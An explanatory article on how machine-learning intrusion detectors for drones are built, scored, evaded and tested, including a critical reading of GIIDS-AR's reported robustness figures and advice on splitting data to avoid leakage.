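# Adversarial robustness of drone intrusion detectors: from benchmark results to operational trust

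## Drones, intrusion detectors and adversarial attacks

An uncrewed aerial vehicle (UAV), or drone, is an aircraft without a crew, together with its flight controller, sensors and radio links. An intrusion is a deliberate attack on that system, such as transmitting false satellite signals to the drone or taking over its control link. Drones record or send telemetry, a stream of position, attitude (orientation), speed, battery and status values. Intrusion detection systems, or detectors, are programs that read a drone's telemetry or network traffic and label each sample as normal or under attack.

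Most detectors in current research are machine-learning models, so an attacker can target the detector as well as the drone by shaping the intrusion to make the model label it normal. Researchers call this evasion, and they call a detector adversarially robust if it keeps working despite such attempts.

### One control cycle

A multicopter needs constant correction to stay level, so its flight controller repeats the same short calculation hundreds of times a second. The documentation of PX4, an open-source autopilot, describes a calculation that starts with sensor readings. The inertial measurement unit (IMU) measures rotation and acceleration. Most PX4 drivers sample it 1,000 times a second and publish the result 250 times a second. A satellite receiver, a barometer and a magnetometer add position, height and heading. An estimator then combines the readings into a state estimate, which gives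 the drone's position, velocity and tilt.

The controller compares that estimate with the flight plan. PX4's *Controller Diagrams* show a chain of loops, in which an error in position produces a target velocity, an error in velocity produces a target tilt and thrust, and an error in tilt produces a target rotation rate. A mixer converts the result into commands for each motor. The sensors register the resulting movement, and the cycle repeats. Parrot's *Drone controller* describes much the same arrangement for that company's drones, running at 200 cycles a second.

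The estimator already contains a crude detector. It uses the IMU to predict what each of the other sensors should read, then discards any reading that differs from the prediction by more than a set number of standard deviations. The *EKF2 Estimation System* page in the documentation for ArduPilot, another open-source autopilot, expresses the difference as a ratio to the limit. Values under 0.3 are typical of good sensors in flight, and the estimator rejects anything over 1. Such a test will catch a GPS position that suddenly jumps 100 metres but may miss one that drifts slowly, because each step is small and the estimate follows it. *Real-Time Bayesian Detection of Drift-Evasive GNSS Spoofing* (2025) addresses this slow spoofing, which conventional detectors that look only at sensor observations fail to identify. According to PX4's documentation, its own check cannot recognise false satellite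 data while the drone is starting up, because it has no baseline for comparison. In the default mode, if the software has no other source of position, it will eventually reset to the satellite position it has been rejecting.

Telemetry leaves the cycle and commands enter it over the radio link. According to the *Protocol Overview* for MAVLink, a common drone messaging protocol, an onboard computer, a ground station and a cloud system typically all need the same data stream. A detector can therefore read it at any of them. An onboard detector has to share a small processor and a battery with the drone's other systems. A detector on the ground has computing power to spare but depends on a link that the attacker may be jamming. Even a working 4G link adds a round trip of 40 to 60 milliseconds, according to the review by Islam, Mahmoud and Sheltami (2025), *AI-Enhanced Intrusion Detection for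 UAV Systems*.

The testbed in *Cyber-Physical Intrusion Detection System for Unmanned Aerial Vehicles* (Hassler, Mughal and Ismail, 2023) illustrates the input a detector receives. A DJI Tello EDU, an 80-gram programmable drone, flew back and forth over four pads about 76 centimetres apart. Every half second it returned 16 values, including height, speed along three axes, pitch, roll, yaw, battery level and motor temperature. These readings are a coarse sample of a process that runs hundreds of times faster. A second computer captured the Wi-Fi traffic and extracted 37 more values, such as frame length, network addresses and the time since the last packet.

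Another, less obvious limit is that the position in telemetry is normally an estimate. If a false GPS signal shifts the estimate five metres east, the controller flies the drone five metres west to correct the error, and the telemetry then shows the drone exactly on course. The detector has to work from side effects, such as an odd tilt during the correction or a disagreement between the satellite receiver and the IMU. Those side effects depend on the platform, meaning the combination of airframe, flight controller, firmware and sensors. If any of the four changes, the same manoeuvre can leave a different trace.

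### The main intrusions

In GPS spoofing, an attacker transmits false satellite signals to make the receiver compute the wrong position. Jamming disrupts the control link or the satellite signal with radio interference. Denial of service floods the drone or its connection with traffic until legitimate commands cannot get through. In Hassler and colleagues' tests, this generally made the Tello land, which its software does after 15 seconds without a signal. In a replay attack, the attacker records genuine packets and resends them later so that the drone repeats an old command. False data injection adds chosen errors to the sensor readings or commands, and a careful attacker keeps them small enough to pass the estimator's check.

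Many unusual flights involve no attacker. *UAV-SEAD* (Kabaoglu and Sariel, 2026) distinguishes a fault (a defect in the system) from an anomaly (a deviation in behaviour) and a failure (the loss of a function). Its dataset holds over 52 hours of data from 1,396 real flights of PX4 drones, and the anomalies have mechanical, electrical and positioning causes that were not deliberately injected. An alarm on such a flight would correctly report an anomaly but falsely report an intrusion. Papers sometimes confuse the two. Islam and colleagues' table of datasets lists ALFA, a collection of fixed-wing flights, as containing GPS spoofing and jamming, but their text describes engine failures and actuator faults, which matches Hassler and colleagues' description. A good score on ALFA is therefore evidence that a detector can recognise engine and actuator faults, not attacks.

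### Two families of detector

A classifier learns from labelled examples of normal flight and attacks. Training adjusts the model until its output separates the two classes, and the model then assigns each new sample to one of them. If the training labels specify the type of intrusion, the classifier can identify the type as well. Islam and colleagues found that this supervised approach dominates the research. Its weakness is its dependence on labels, because the classifier has no examples of intrusions that its makers did not record.

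A detector will also use any pattern that happens to separate the labels. In Hassler and colleagues' data, the most informative flight values included flight time, battery level and motor temperature. They attribute this to attacks disrupting the flight, which is plausible. But all three values change steadily during any flight, and each attack began partway through one, so a model could have learned to treat elapsed time as a sign of attack.

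An anomaly detector learns only from normal flight data. The usual version is an autoencoder, a neural network that compresses each sample into a few numbers and then rebuilds the original from them. After training, it rebuilds normal samples well and unfamiliar ones badly, so the detector raises an alarm when the rebuilding error passes a threshold. *Unsupervised Maneuver-Aware Acoustic Fault Detection for Autonomous Drones* (2026) calls this approach dominant in acoustic monitoring, where researchers apply it to the sound of propellers and machinery. Other detectors draw the smallest possible boundary around normal data and flag whatever falls outside it.

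Training such a model requires no staged attacks, and in principle it can catch new kinds of intrusion. However, unfamiliar but harmless behaviour also raises the score. Islam and colleagues describe false alarms rising from around 1% to 8 or 9% when a mission changes, for instance when the operator turns on a camera or switches flight mode. This is an example of distribution shift, a difference between a detector's training data and the data it receives in use.

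*AI-driven Intrusion Detection for UAV in Smart Urban Ecosystems* (Khanfor, Hamadi and colleagues, 2026) describes three kinds of detector beyond these two families: those that match known attack signatures, those that enforce hand-written rules of behaviour, and hybrids that combine methods. A hand-written rule, such as one that no drone can cover a kilometre in one second, needs no training data.

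### Scoring a detector

Every score in this literature comes from a count of four outcomes. Take an invented test of 10,000 samples, of which 500 come from attacked flights:

| | Alarm | No alarm |
|---|---:|---:|
| Attacked samples (500) | 300 | 200 |
| Normal samples (9,500) | 95 | 9,405 |

The detection rate, or recall, is the share of attacked samples that raise an alarm: 300 / 500, or 60%. The false alarm rate is the share of normal samples that do: 95 / 9,500, or 1%. Accuracy is the share of all samples with the right label: (300 + 9,405) / 10,000, or about 97%. F1 combines the detection rate with precision, the share of alarms that are genuine, here 300 / 395 or 76%. The formula is

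F1 = 2 × precision × detection rate / (precision + detection rate),

which comes to 67%.

So a detector that misses two in five attacked samples is 97% accurate, and a program that never raised an alarm would be 95% accurate. This example is not extreme, since Islam and colleagues note that normal samples often make up more than 90% of a drone dataset.

F1 is harder to inflate this way, but it also depends on the mix of samples. Hassler and colleagues' combined dataset has 12,741 normal samples and 16,843 attacked ones. On that mix, the same imaginary detector's accuracy falls to 77% and its F1 rises to 75%, even though its detection rate is still 60% and its false alarm rate is still 1%. The detection rate and false alarm rate are safer for comparing tests, and a paper that reports only accuracy leaves out most of what an operator needs.

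### What "deep" adds

A deep model is a neural network with several layers, which can build its own intermediate features from raw readings. Some deep models also read samples in sequence, so they can use the order of events. Hassler and colleagues compared a support vector machine (a classical classifier) with three networks on the same data. When they trained on false data injection alone and averaged the results over four intrusion types, the support vector machine reached an F1 of 69%, and a plain network that takes each sample separately reached 71%. A recurrent network and a convolutional network, which both use the time order, reached 76% and 80% respectively, so most of the gain came with the models that use time. With three intrusion types in the training data, the gap between the lowest and highest scores narrowed to about six points, from 90% to 96%.

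Many published systems use deep learning for only part of the task. An ensemble combines several models, and in a stacking ensemble a final model takes the outputs of the others as its input. *GIIDS* (Generalized Intelligent Intrusion Detection System) is intended as a single detector for many kinds of drone, and Kabir reports that a "deep stacking ensemble" performed best in this line of work. In *Ensemble Learning-Based Intrusion Detection System for Aerial Base Stations*, Richeson, Aboelmagd and colleagues apply an ensemble to drones that carry mobile-network equipment and take evasion into account. Islam and colleagues reproduced a simpler combination, in which an autoencoder compresses the data and a random forest (a vote among many decision trees) or another classical model assigns the label.

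If a detector combines a neural network with a decision tree, testing the robustness of the network alone does not test the complete system. An attacker who knows the network can use its gradient to calculate which small change to the input will move its output most. A decision tree has no useful gradient, so the attacker has to search for such a change in another way.

### Evasion, with numbers

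An autoencoder might read three values, each scaled from 0 to 1, and raise an alarm when the mean squared reconstruction error exceeds 0.05. Islam and colleagues review one drone detector whose error stayed below that level when there was no attack. During a spoofing attack, the drone speeds up and tilts to correct an error that does not exist. In this example, the attacker may change each value by at most 0.05, a limit called the perturbation budget and written ε.

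| | Rebuilt value | Reading under attack | Squared error | Reading after evasion | Squared error |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Ground speed | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.1600 | 0.85 | 0.1225 |
| Roll | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.0100 | 0.35 | 0.0025 |
| Pitch | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.0100 | 0.55 | 0.0025 |
| Mean (the score) | | | 0.0600 | | 0.0425 |

The score drops from 0.060 to 0.0425, so the alarm does not sound. If full scale on the speed channel is 20 metres a second, the attacker gave up only one metre a second, and the spoofing continues almost unchanged. The table holds the rebuilt values fixed for simplicity; in a real autoencoder they would shift a little with the input. A classifier fails in the same way when a small change moves its attack probability from just above the cut-off to just below it.

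The arithmetic depends on the attacker being able to set these numbers. When a drone is in the air, however, the attacker transmits a radio signal, and the receiver, estimator and controller all act on it before any telemetry exists. Aboelmagd, Mishra and colleagues observe that most work on drone detectors also assumes that the attacker has access to the model's internals or its training data. Defenders can use adversarial training, which adds evasive examples to the training data.

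### Two meanings of "novel attack"

Papers on drone detectors often claim protection against novel, unseen or "zero-day" attacks. This can mean that the type of intrusion was absent from training, as when a detector trained on jamming encounters a replay attack. It can also mean that the evasion method was absent, as when an attacker disguises GPS spoofing, which the detector normally recognizes well, with a technique the developers never tried. Success against new intrusion types is poor evidence of success against new evasion methods, and vice versa. For example, an anomaly detector may flag an entirely new intrusion but miss it after a small perturbation like the one in the table, and a classifier hardened against several evasion methods may fail to detect a type of intrusion it has no label for.

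Hassler and colleagues tested for unseen intrusion types, but their reported scores also include types the models had trained on. They trained each model on one of four intrusions (denial of service, replay, false data injection, and an "evil twin", a rogue access point that imitates the drone's own) and averaged its scores over all four. The best F1, 80%, includes the type used in training. If that model scored 98% on the familiar type, its average on the three unseen ones would be about 74%. The 96% reported after training on three types comes from a pool in which only denial of service was new. Denial of service was not entirely new either, because the evil-twin attack included a brief one to break the original connection. None of these tests involved attempts to evade the detector.

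Published accuracy scores for drone intrusion detectors are very high. *An Efficient Privacy-preserving Intrusion Detection Scheme for UAV Swarm Networks* (Gharami and Moni, 2025) reports accuracies from 96.85% to 99.99% on four datasets. One of the four is UKM-IDS, and Islam and colleagues list a dataset with nearly the same name, UKM-IDS20, as university network traffic without drone telemetry. *GIIDS-AR* (Kabir, Mowla and colleagues, 2026) reports both 99.0% accuracy after adversarial training and effective detection across different drone platforms. Someone who has to approve a detector for a drone that was in none of these datasets, against an attacker who has read the papers, needs to know what, if anything, a benchmark score shows about unseen drones and unseen attacks.

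## What a published cross-platform robustness result shows

Kabir and colleagues made the most direct published claim that one detector can both work across different drones and resist evasion. They described their system, GIIDS-AR (AR stands for adversarial robustness), in the journal *Computer Networks* in January 2026. It extends GIIDS, which researchers from Ewha Womans University in Seoul and the Swedish institute RISE presented at a conference in February 2025. Both systems are meant for urban air mobility, the planned use of drones and other small aircraft over cities, where one detector might have to protect aircraft made by many manufacturers.

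According to the abstract of the 2026 paper, evasion cut the accuracy of GIIDS to 72% when the attacker did not know the detector's internals (a black-box test), and recall fell to 49.9% when the attacker did (a white-box test). Kabir and colleagues then applied adversarial training and report 99.0% accuracy, an F1 of 99.8% and an AUC (explained below) of 1.00. They conclude that the hardened detector generalises across platforms, and that the techniques behind this generality also help make it robust.

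These conclusions depend on details that the abstract leaves out, such as the names of the drones. Anyone thinking of relying on GIIDS-AR should look for them in the article's methods and results tables. Readers can, however, check some of the headline numbers with simple arithmetic.

### How the detector works

GIIDS addresses the problem that sensor values that are normal on one drone may be unusual on another. Its designers engineered new features from a broad set of sensor parameters, selected the most useful and trained a stacking ensemble. GIIDS-AR keeps this design, which the abstract describes as "layered modeling, time-aware feature encoding, and ensemble learning", and adds adversarial training.

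Time-aware features usually describe how a reading changes, for example the climb over the last second or the average tilt over the last five. They can carry over between drones better than raw values do. A heavy drone and a light one may tilt by different amounts in the same wind, but on both, the distance covered in a second should agree with the reported speed. However, a feature defined as "change since the last sample" also depends on how often the drone reports. A drone climbing at 5 metres a second rises 2.5 metres between samples if it reports twice a second, and 2 centimetres if it reports 250 times a second, so the feature would differ by a factor of 125 between two drones doing the same thing. Kabir and colleagues do not specify in the abstract how their encoding handles this.

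In stacking, the developer normally divides the training data into, say, five parts, trains each first-layer model on four of them and records its predictions on the fifth. Repeating this for each part gives every sample a prediction from a model that did not train on it. The final model learns from those predictions. If it learned from predictions on samples the first-layer models had trained on, it would give too much weight to whichever model had memorised the most.

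What the final model learns depends on how the developer divides the data. If the five parts are random, every drone appears in all of them, and the final model learns which first-layer models to rely on for familiar drones. It would learn which to rely on for an unfamiliar drone if each part were a different drone, and those models may differ. The designers describe their ensembles as "multi-stage cross-validated", which could mean either method.

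### The range of scores in the first paper

In *GIIDS*, the stacking ensembles reached an AUC of 92% to 100% across different cross-validations. Kabir gives the top as 99.9% in the conference's copy of the abstract. The bottom of the range matters more than this small difference.

AUC is the area under the curve that plots detection rate against false alarm rate as the alarm threshold varies. It equals the probability that the detector gives a randomly chosen attacked sample a higher score than a randomly chosen normal one, so random guessing gets 50%. The difference between an AUC of 92% and one of 99.9% matters a lot to an operator who can tolerate few false alarms. If the scores of normal and attacked samples follow two bell curves of equal width, and the operator sets the threshold for a 1% false alarm rate, a detector with an AUC of 99.9% catches about 98% of attacked samples, while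 one with an AUC of 92% catches about 37%.

It would help to know which test produced the 92%. The designers used two cross-validation techniques but do not name them in the abstract. If one split the samples at random and the other left out a whole drone at a time, the lower scores may well have come from the second, and 92% would be the better guide to performance on a new drone. If both split the samples at random, neither end of the range is evidence about performance on new drones.

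A high AUC on each platform also doesn't show that a threshold set on one will work on another. Suppose that on one drone normal samples score between 0.1 and 0.3 and attacked ones between 0.5 and 0.7. On another, normal samples score between 0.5 and 0.6 and attacked ones between 0.8 and 0.9. The AUC is 100% on each drone, but a threshold of 0.4, which makes no errors on the first, would raise a false alarm on every normal sample from the second.

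### What "previously unseen data" could mean

Kabir and colleagues tested GIIDS-AR on "cross-dataset splits of live and simulated UAV telemetry", which they say ensures resilience on previously unseen data. This could mean that they trained on one dataset and tested on another, or that they pooled several datasets and then split the pool. The first would be a much harder test, because pooling could put samples from the same drone, or even the same flight, on both sides of the split. In the abstract, they don't name the datasets or platforms, or mention testing on a held-out platform, meaning a drone that contributed nothing to training, tuning or threshold setting.

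The datasets' names matter because two datasets can have a lot in common. *UAV Attack Dataset*, by Whelan, Sangarapillai and colleagues, provides live and simulated flights. The simulated flights cover several airframes, including quadcopters and planes, but the live flights all use the Holybro S500, and every experiment uses the same version of the PX4 autopilot. Training a detector on the simulated flights and testing it on the live ones would therefore introduce real sensors and possibly a new airframe, but not a new autopilot. Whelan and colleagues also warn that the simulated data is less accurate and recommend using the live data where possible.

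Mixing live and simulated flights can also inflate a detector's score. If most of the attacked samples come from a simulator and most of the normal ones from real flights, a model can score well by recognising the simulator, whose sensor noise is likely to be more regular. A table counting the normal and attacked samples in each dataset would reveal this imbalance.

Even the harder kind of split can test a detector on unseen data that contains only intrusion types and evasion methods already used in training. The abstract ends by claiming that the system can protect drone networks against "evolving cyber threats". Supporting that claim would require at least one test on an intrusion or evasion method that the developers had kept out of training, and the abstract does not mention one.

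### How far the detector fell

The two results under evasion use different measures, so they do not show which attack did more damage. Accuracy depends on the mix of samples. Suppose that the attacker alters only the attacked samples and that the false alarm rate stays at 1%. The same two published figures then have very different meanings:

| Share of test samples under attack | Detection rate if accuracy is 72% (black-box) | Detection rate reported (white-box) |
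|---:|---:|---:|
| 30% | 9% | 49.9% |
| 50% | 45% | 49.9% |
| 80% | 65% | 49.9% |

In the top row, the attacker who knew less did far more harm. That would be a warning sign about the test, because an attacker with full knowledge can always use the black-box method too. If a white-box attack does worse than a black-box one, the researchers have probably not found the best white-box attack, and the detector's true detection rate under attack is lower than reported. In the bottom row, the attacker who knew more did more harm, as expected. The abstract does not give the mix.

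The 49.9% is also ambiguous. If it is the detection rate, about half of the attacked samples got past the detector. But some papers report recall averaged over the two classes, normal and attacked. A detector that gives every sample the same label scores 50% on that average, because it gets one class entirely right and the other entirely wrong. If the 49.9% is this average, the white-box attack left GIIDS unable to tell the classes apart.

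"Black-box" also covers both attackers who can send the detector inputs and see its outputs, and attackers who never interact with it. *Impact of Query and Non-Query Black-Box Evasion Attacks*, by Aboelmagd, Mishra and colleagues, treats the two separately. Kabir and colleagues also ran transfer attacks, in which the attacker prepares evasive inputs on a substitute model and then uses them on the real detector. Their abstract contains no score for these attacks, although they may be the most realistic of the three for an attacker who can build a similar detector but cannot reach the one on the drone.

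None of the figures comes with a perturbation budget, the limit on how far the attacker can shift each value. A recall of 49.9% would be alarming if that limit were 1% of the value's range, but much less so if it were 30%, because a change that large might stop the intrusion itself from working.

### Accuracy of 99.0% and F1 of 99.8%

The scores after adversarial training raise a different problem, because the accuracy and the F1 cannot both describe the same set of decisions. F1 can be written in terms of counts:

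F1 = 2 × detected attacks / (2 × detected attacks + false alarms + missed attacks).

Take a test of 10,000 samples. At 99.0% accuracy, the detector labels 100 of them wrongly, and each of those errors is either a false alarm or a missed attack. F1 is highest when the number of detected attacks is as large as possible. The extreme case is a test in which all 9,900 correct answers are detected attacks:

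F1 = 19,800 / (19,800 + 100) = 99.5%.

At 99.0% accuracy, the highest possible F1 is 99.0% if half of the samples are attacks, but it drops sharply if attacks are rare. Ordinary results fall below this maximum. Whelan and colleagues have a separate, purely simulated dataset, also called *UAV Attack Dataset*, in which 30 seconds of GPS spoofing occur in a flight of about 20 minutes. About 2.5% of the flight is therefore under attack, or 250 samples in 10,000. A detector with 99.0% accuracy would make 100 errors on those 10,000 samples, so its F1 could not exceed 500 / 600, or 83%.

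An F1 of 99.8% allows at most 40 errors in 10,000 samples, so accuracy on that test must have been at least 99.6%. Rounding can't explain the reported 99.0%, because even an accuracy of 99.05%, the highest that could round to 99.0%, limits F1 to about 99.5%.

Averaging over several tests doesn't explain the mismatch between accuracy and F1 either, provided that both figures are averages over the same tests. On any single test, F1 falls short of 100% by at least half as much as accuracy does, so the same is true of the averages. Accuracy here falls short by 1 percentage point, so F1 should fall short by at least 0.5 points, but it falls short by only 0.2.

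Unless one of them is a misprint, the two figures must therefore come from different tests or different kinds of average. For instance, the accuracy might be a mean over all the evasion tests and the F1 the best single result. The GIIDS abstract describes a two-way decision between attack and non-attack, and with two classes the limit holds however F1 is averaged. If F1 were instead averaged over many types of intrusion, it could exceed the limit when the errors are concentrated in one or two types.

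A reader therefore cannot combine GIIDS-AR's 99.0% accuracy and 99.8% F1 to work out how many attacks it misses, although both scores would be excellent. The detection rate must have been at least 99.6% on the test that produced the F1, because even a detector with no false alarms needs that rate to reach 99.8%. It could have been much lower on the test that produced the accuracy. If 10% of those samples were attacked and all of the errors were missed attacks, the detection rate would be 90%.

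The AUC of 1.00 could be rounded from any value of 0.995 or higher, so it doesn't show that some threshold separates the two classes without error, as an exact 1.00 would. Under the same bell-curve assumption as before, an AUC of 0.995 corresponds to a detection rate of about 91% at a 1% false alarm rate.

More basically, it is unclear whether these scores come from ordinary or evasive samples. Kabir and colleagues write that adversarial training "restored original performance", but their abstract does not give the original accuracy. If the 99.0% was measured on ordinary data, it shows that hardening did not spoil the detector for everyday use. If it was measured on evasive data, it would be evidence of robustness, and the strength of that evidence would depend on how the researchers made the samples. Samples made to fool the original GIIDS exploit the weaknesses it had before adversarial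 training. The training may have removed those weaknesses and left others, which an attacker could find by attacking the hardened detector. The abstract does not mention fresh attacks on the hardened model or name the evasion methods used in training or testing.

GIIDS-AR is hard to compare with its competitors. Islam and colleagues note that the field lacks standard benchmarks and real drone datasets, so scores of 99.0% in one paper and 97% in another usually come from different drones, intrusions and mixes of samples.

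### Does generalisation make a detector robust?

Kabir and colleagues conclude that generalisation techniques "inherently contribute to adversarial robustness". If so, a developer who builds a detector for many drones also gets some protection against evasion without extra work.

A detector that has to work on several drones may be harder to fool because it cannot rely on the quirks of one drone, which are often easy for an attacker to imitate. If the detector uses a broad set of sensor parameters, the attacker may have to alter many values consistently. An ensemble may also be harder to fool than one model if its members make different mistakes.

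But generalisation could also help the attacker. Suppose a survey drone never tilts more than 15 degrees in normal flight and a racing drone often tilts by 50. A detector built only for the survey drone can treat a 30-degree tilt as suspicious. If a detector covers both drones and can't tell which one it is monitoring, it has to accept that tilt as normal, so an attack could tilt the survey drone further without being detected. The members of an ensemble may also share weaknesses, since they learn from the same data.

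Only a controlled comparison can show which effect is larger. It would need four detectors, with and without the generalisation techniques, and with and without adversarial training. The abstract covers two of them:

| | Without adversarial training | With adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| Without generalisation techniques | No result | No result |
| With generalisation techniques | GIIDS: 72% accuracy (black-box), 49.9% recall (white-box) | GIIDS-AR: 99.0% accuracy, 99.8% F1 |

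The effect of generalisation is the difference between the top row and the bottom row, and the top row is empty. If a similar detector without generalisation techniques had a recall of 20% under the same white-box attack, the conclusion would be well supported. A recall of 50% would suggest that the techniques made no difference, and 70% that they did harm. The results in the abstract improve from left to right, which is the effect of adversarial training. For generalisation alone, they show only that a detector designed to be general still lost about half of its recall, or more, under attack.

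A test of whether training on many platforms improves robustness would have to keep everything else the same, including the type of model. In *Evaluating Adversarial Robustness of AI Intrusion Detection Systems Using Automated Traffic Generation*, Aoudi and Al-Aqrabi ran black-box evasion tests on four kinds of detector for ordinary network traffic, from logistic regression to a convolutional network, and found that robustness depended on the model's architecture. Comparing GIIDS with a single neural network would therefore mix the effect of generalisation with the effect of choosing a different model. Richeson and colleagues come closer to a useful comparison for drones. Their ensemble had an accuracy loss of 3% under evasion, compared with 20% for benchmark detectors. That supports the use of ensembles, which are one ingredient of GIIDS, but does not test the effect of training on many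 platforms.

A team that already has the data and the attack code could run the experiment without much extra work. It could train GIIDS on a single platform, attack it with the same budget as the version trained on several, and compare the two versions' detection rates on that platform. It could then repeat the test without the time-aware features, and again with one model in place of the ensemble, to find out which techniques help.

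### Questions for any robustness claim

Most of these problems are common to the whole field, and a reader can look for them in any paper that reports a robust drone detector:

1. Which platforms supplied the test data, and did any of them also supply data for training, feature selection or threshold setting?
2. Does each score describe ordinary samples or evasive ones?
3. What could the attacker see, which values could the attacker change, and by how much?
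4. After hardening the detector, did the researchers prepare new attacks against it, including some by methods that they had not used in training?
5. How many detected attacks, missed attacks, false alarms and correctly labelled normal samples are behind each score, for each platform and each evasion method?
6. Can the scores all be true of the same test? If F1 falls short of 100% by less than half as much as accuracy does, they cannot.
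7. If the paper credits a particular technique for the robustness, how did the same detector do without it under an equally strong attack?

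## Building a test from drones and attacks the detector has not seen

A detector's score is evidence about new drones or intrusions only if the developer kept them out of training. Readers therefore need to know how the developer divided the data, but many papers describe this in one sentence. Gharami and Moni, for example, report an 80/20 split between training and test sets but do not specify whether they divided rows, flights or drones.

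### Six ways to split the data

Suppose a team has four drones, A to D. Each has made 25 flights: five normal ones, and five under each of GPS spoofing, jamming, replay and false data injection. The telemetry has ten rows a second. The team could divide this data in at least six ways, listed here roughly from the weakest test to the strongest:

| What the team divides | What is new in the test | Claim that a good score supports |
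|---|---|---|
| Random rows | Moments between the training rows | The detector can fill gaps in flights it trained on |
| Blocks of time | Other parts of the same flights | It keeps working as a familiar flight continues |
| Whole recordings | Flights | It works on the next flight of a familiar drone, under familiar intrusions |
| Whole platforms | A drone | It works on a new drone, under familiar intrusions |
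| Whole intrusion types | An intrusion | It recognises a new intrusion on a familiar drone |
| Platform and intrusion type together | Both | It recognises a new intrusion on a new drone |

When test rows are chosen at random, each has neighbours recorded a tenth of a second before and after it. In an 80/20 split, at least one of these neighbours has a 96% chance of being in the training set. A model can then score well by finding the most similar training row and copying its label. This is called leakage, which means that the training and test data share information that will not be available in use.

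Splitting the data into blocks of time removes most of these near-copies, but the test data still come from the same flights as the training data, with the same wind, payload and calibration errors. If the detector reads windows of several seconds, the team also has to discard some data on either side of each cut so that windows on opposite sides don't share rows.

A split by whole recordings should treat the onboard log and radio capture of one flight as a single recording, and likewise two files from one session. *EchoHawk* (2026), a study of detecting drones by their sound, compares splitting by file with keeping each recording session and source together. At a 5% false alarm rate, a random forest's detection rate fell from 93.7% to 87.5% with the stricter split.

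Testing a detector on a held-out platform requires at least three platforms: one for training, one for tuning and one for the test. Holding out an intrusion type means holding out closely related types too. For example, if denial of service is held out, the evil-twin attack should be as well.

New platforms and new intrusions test different abilities, and a good score on one cannot stand in for the other. Fortunately, a team can measure both with a single trained detector. If it holds out drone D and false data injection, the 16 combinations of drone and intrusion fall into four groups:

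| | Spoofing, jamming, replay | False data injection |
|---|---|---|
| Drones A to C | Training and tuning, with some flights kept back as a baseline test | Test of a new intrusion |
| Drone D | Test of a new drone | Test of both |

Comparing the four scores shows whether the drone, the intrusion or the combination caused a drop. The false alarm rate for drone D comes from its normal flights. Only five flights fall in the bottom right cell, so the team should repeat the exercise for each of the 16 pairs. It should report every result, because an average could hide one drone on which the detector fails completely.

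Even a sound split can leak information about the test data into training if the team processes the data before splitting it. SMOTE, a common processing step, balances the classes by creating artificial samples between real ones. If the team runs it before the split, some training samples will be blends of test samples. Scaling before the split causes a milder version of the same problem, because the minimum and maximum of the whole dataset include the test flights.

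### How a model memorises recordings

*How Much Do RF Drone Benchmarks Overstate?* (Shulman, 2026) examines leakage in radio-based drone identification, where a classifier identifies a drone's model from the transmissions a receiver picks up. Researchers usually cut a few long recordings into many short segments. Segments from one recording share the same background interference and the same path between transmitter and receiver, so a classifier can learn to recognise the recording. If every recording has one label, that is enough to get the label right.

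Whether this shortcut exists depends on the number of recordings and the number of features. Any three points on a sheet of paper, unless they lie in a line, can go into two groups in any way you like with one straight line between the groups. With four points, some groupings are impossible. More features mean more dimensions, and the number of points that a flat boundary can always separate grows with them. Shulman treats each recording as one point and uses a theorem by Thomas Cover. For N recordings and p features that differ between recordings, the probability that a linear classifier (through the origin) can separate a given labelling is

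P = 2^(1−N) × [C(N−1, 0) + C(N−1, 1) + … + C(N−1, p−1)],

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. The probability is 1 when N is no larger than p, and falls to one half when N is twice p. Shulman writes R for the number of recordings in each of two classes and d for the number of features, which gives the rule of thumb 2R ≲ d: memorisation is easy while the total number of recordings is no larger than the number of features.

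Memorisation is still possible above that threshold. In Shulman's simulation, 19 of the 20 features differ between recordings for reasons unrelated to the class. With 32 recordings, well past the threshold, the formula still gives about an 86% chance that a linear classifier can memorise them. With 64, the chance is close to zero, but a random forest, which can draw more complicated boundaries, still scored 97% on randomly split segments and only 54% on whole held-out recordings, little better than guessing.

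The simulation also shows what happens as recordings become more distinctive. Shulman set the true difference between the classes so that no classifier could exceed about 65% on a new recording. With eight recordings per class, the random forest's balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on each class) was:

| Strength of recording-specific differences | Random segments | Whole recordings held out |
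|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 | 63% | 62% |
| 1 | 90% | 57% |
| 4 | 100% | 50% |

As the recordings differ more from one another, the two scores move in opposite directions, and the detector appears to perform better while actually performing worse.

Shulman found the same pattern in DroneRF, a public dataset of real drone transmissions. It has four independent recordings of each of two Parrot models, the AR and the Bebop, but only one of a third drone and one of the background without a drone. For telling the AR from the Bebop, macro-F1 (the average of the per-class F1 scores) was 0.74 with randomly split segments and 0.46 with whole recordings held out, which is about what guessing would achieve. In a separate comparison, grouping segments by file accounted for almost the entire drop, from 0.74 to 0.53, and merging the two files that covered each flight changed the score by less than 0.01.

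With only eight recordings, the true uncertainty is larger than Shulman's 95% interval of 0.44 to 0.47 for the lower score, because the interval comes from resampling individual predictions, thousands of which may come from the same recording. The study also has no clean result for detecting whether a drone is present. The AUC for that task hardly changed, from 0.985 to 0.978, but there was only one background recording, and both tests used parts of it for both training and testing.

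These results concern identifying drones rather than detecting attacks on them, so they apply to intrusion detectors only by analogy. Telemetry does have traits specific to each recording, such as a compass offset or the effects of a worn propeller or the day's wind. But a flight in which an attack starts halfway has two labels, so a model that recognises the flight also needs a cue to how much of it has passed. In the Tello data, flight time and battery level provide that cue.

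Repeated readings are another way the Tello test data could leak into training. The Wi-Fi capture recorded data much more often than the drone, which gave a physical reading every half second. To combine the two, Hassler and colleagues repeated the most recent reading from each source at every timestamp. The combined data has 29,584 rows but at most 6,236 distinct physical readings, so each reading appears in nearly five rows on average. They describe a 3:1 split of samples and do not mention keeping each flight entirely in one set. If they split the rows at random, a test row whose reading appears in five rows would have a more than 99% chance of sharing that reading with a training row.

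Anyone who reuses the data can avoid this by splitting it by flight, although it may take some work. *Cyber-Physical Dataset for UAVs Under Normal Operations and Cyber-Attacks*, the data's repository page, describes a single file with both normal and attacked flights. If that file has no flight numbers, they can separate the flights at the points where the flight time drops back to zero.

### Splitting by time when flights are scarce

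Some datasets have too few recordings to hold any out. TLM:UAV, a set of simulated quadrotor telemetry, covers normal flight and faults in the GPS, accelerometer, engine and remote control. Gharami and Moni's intrusion detector reached 96.85% accuracy on it.

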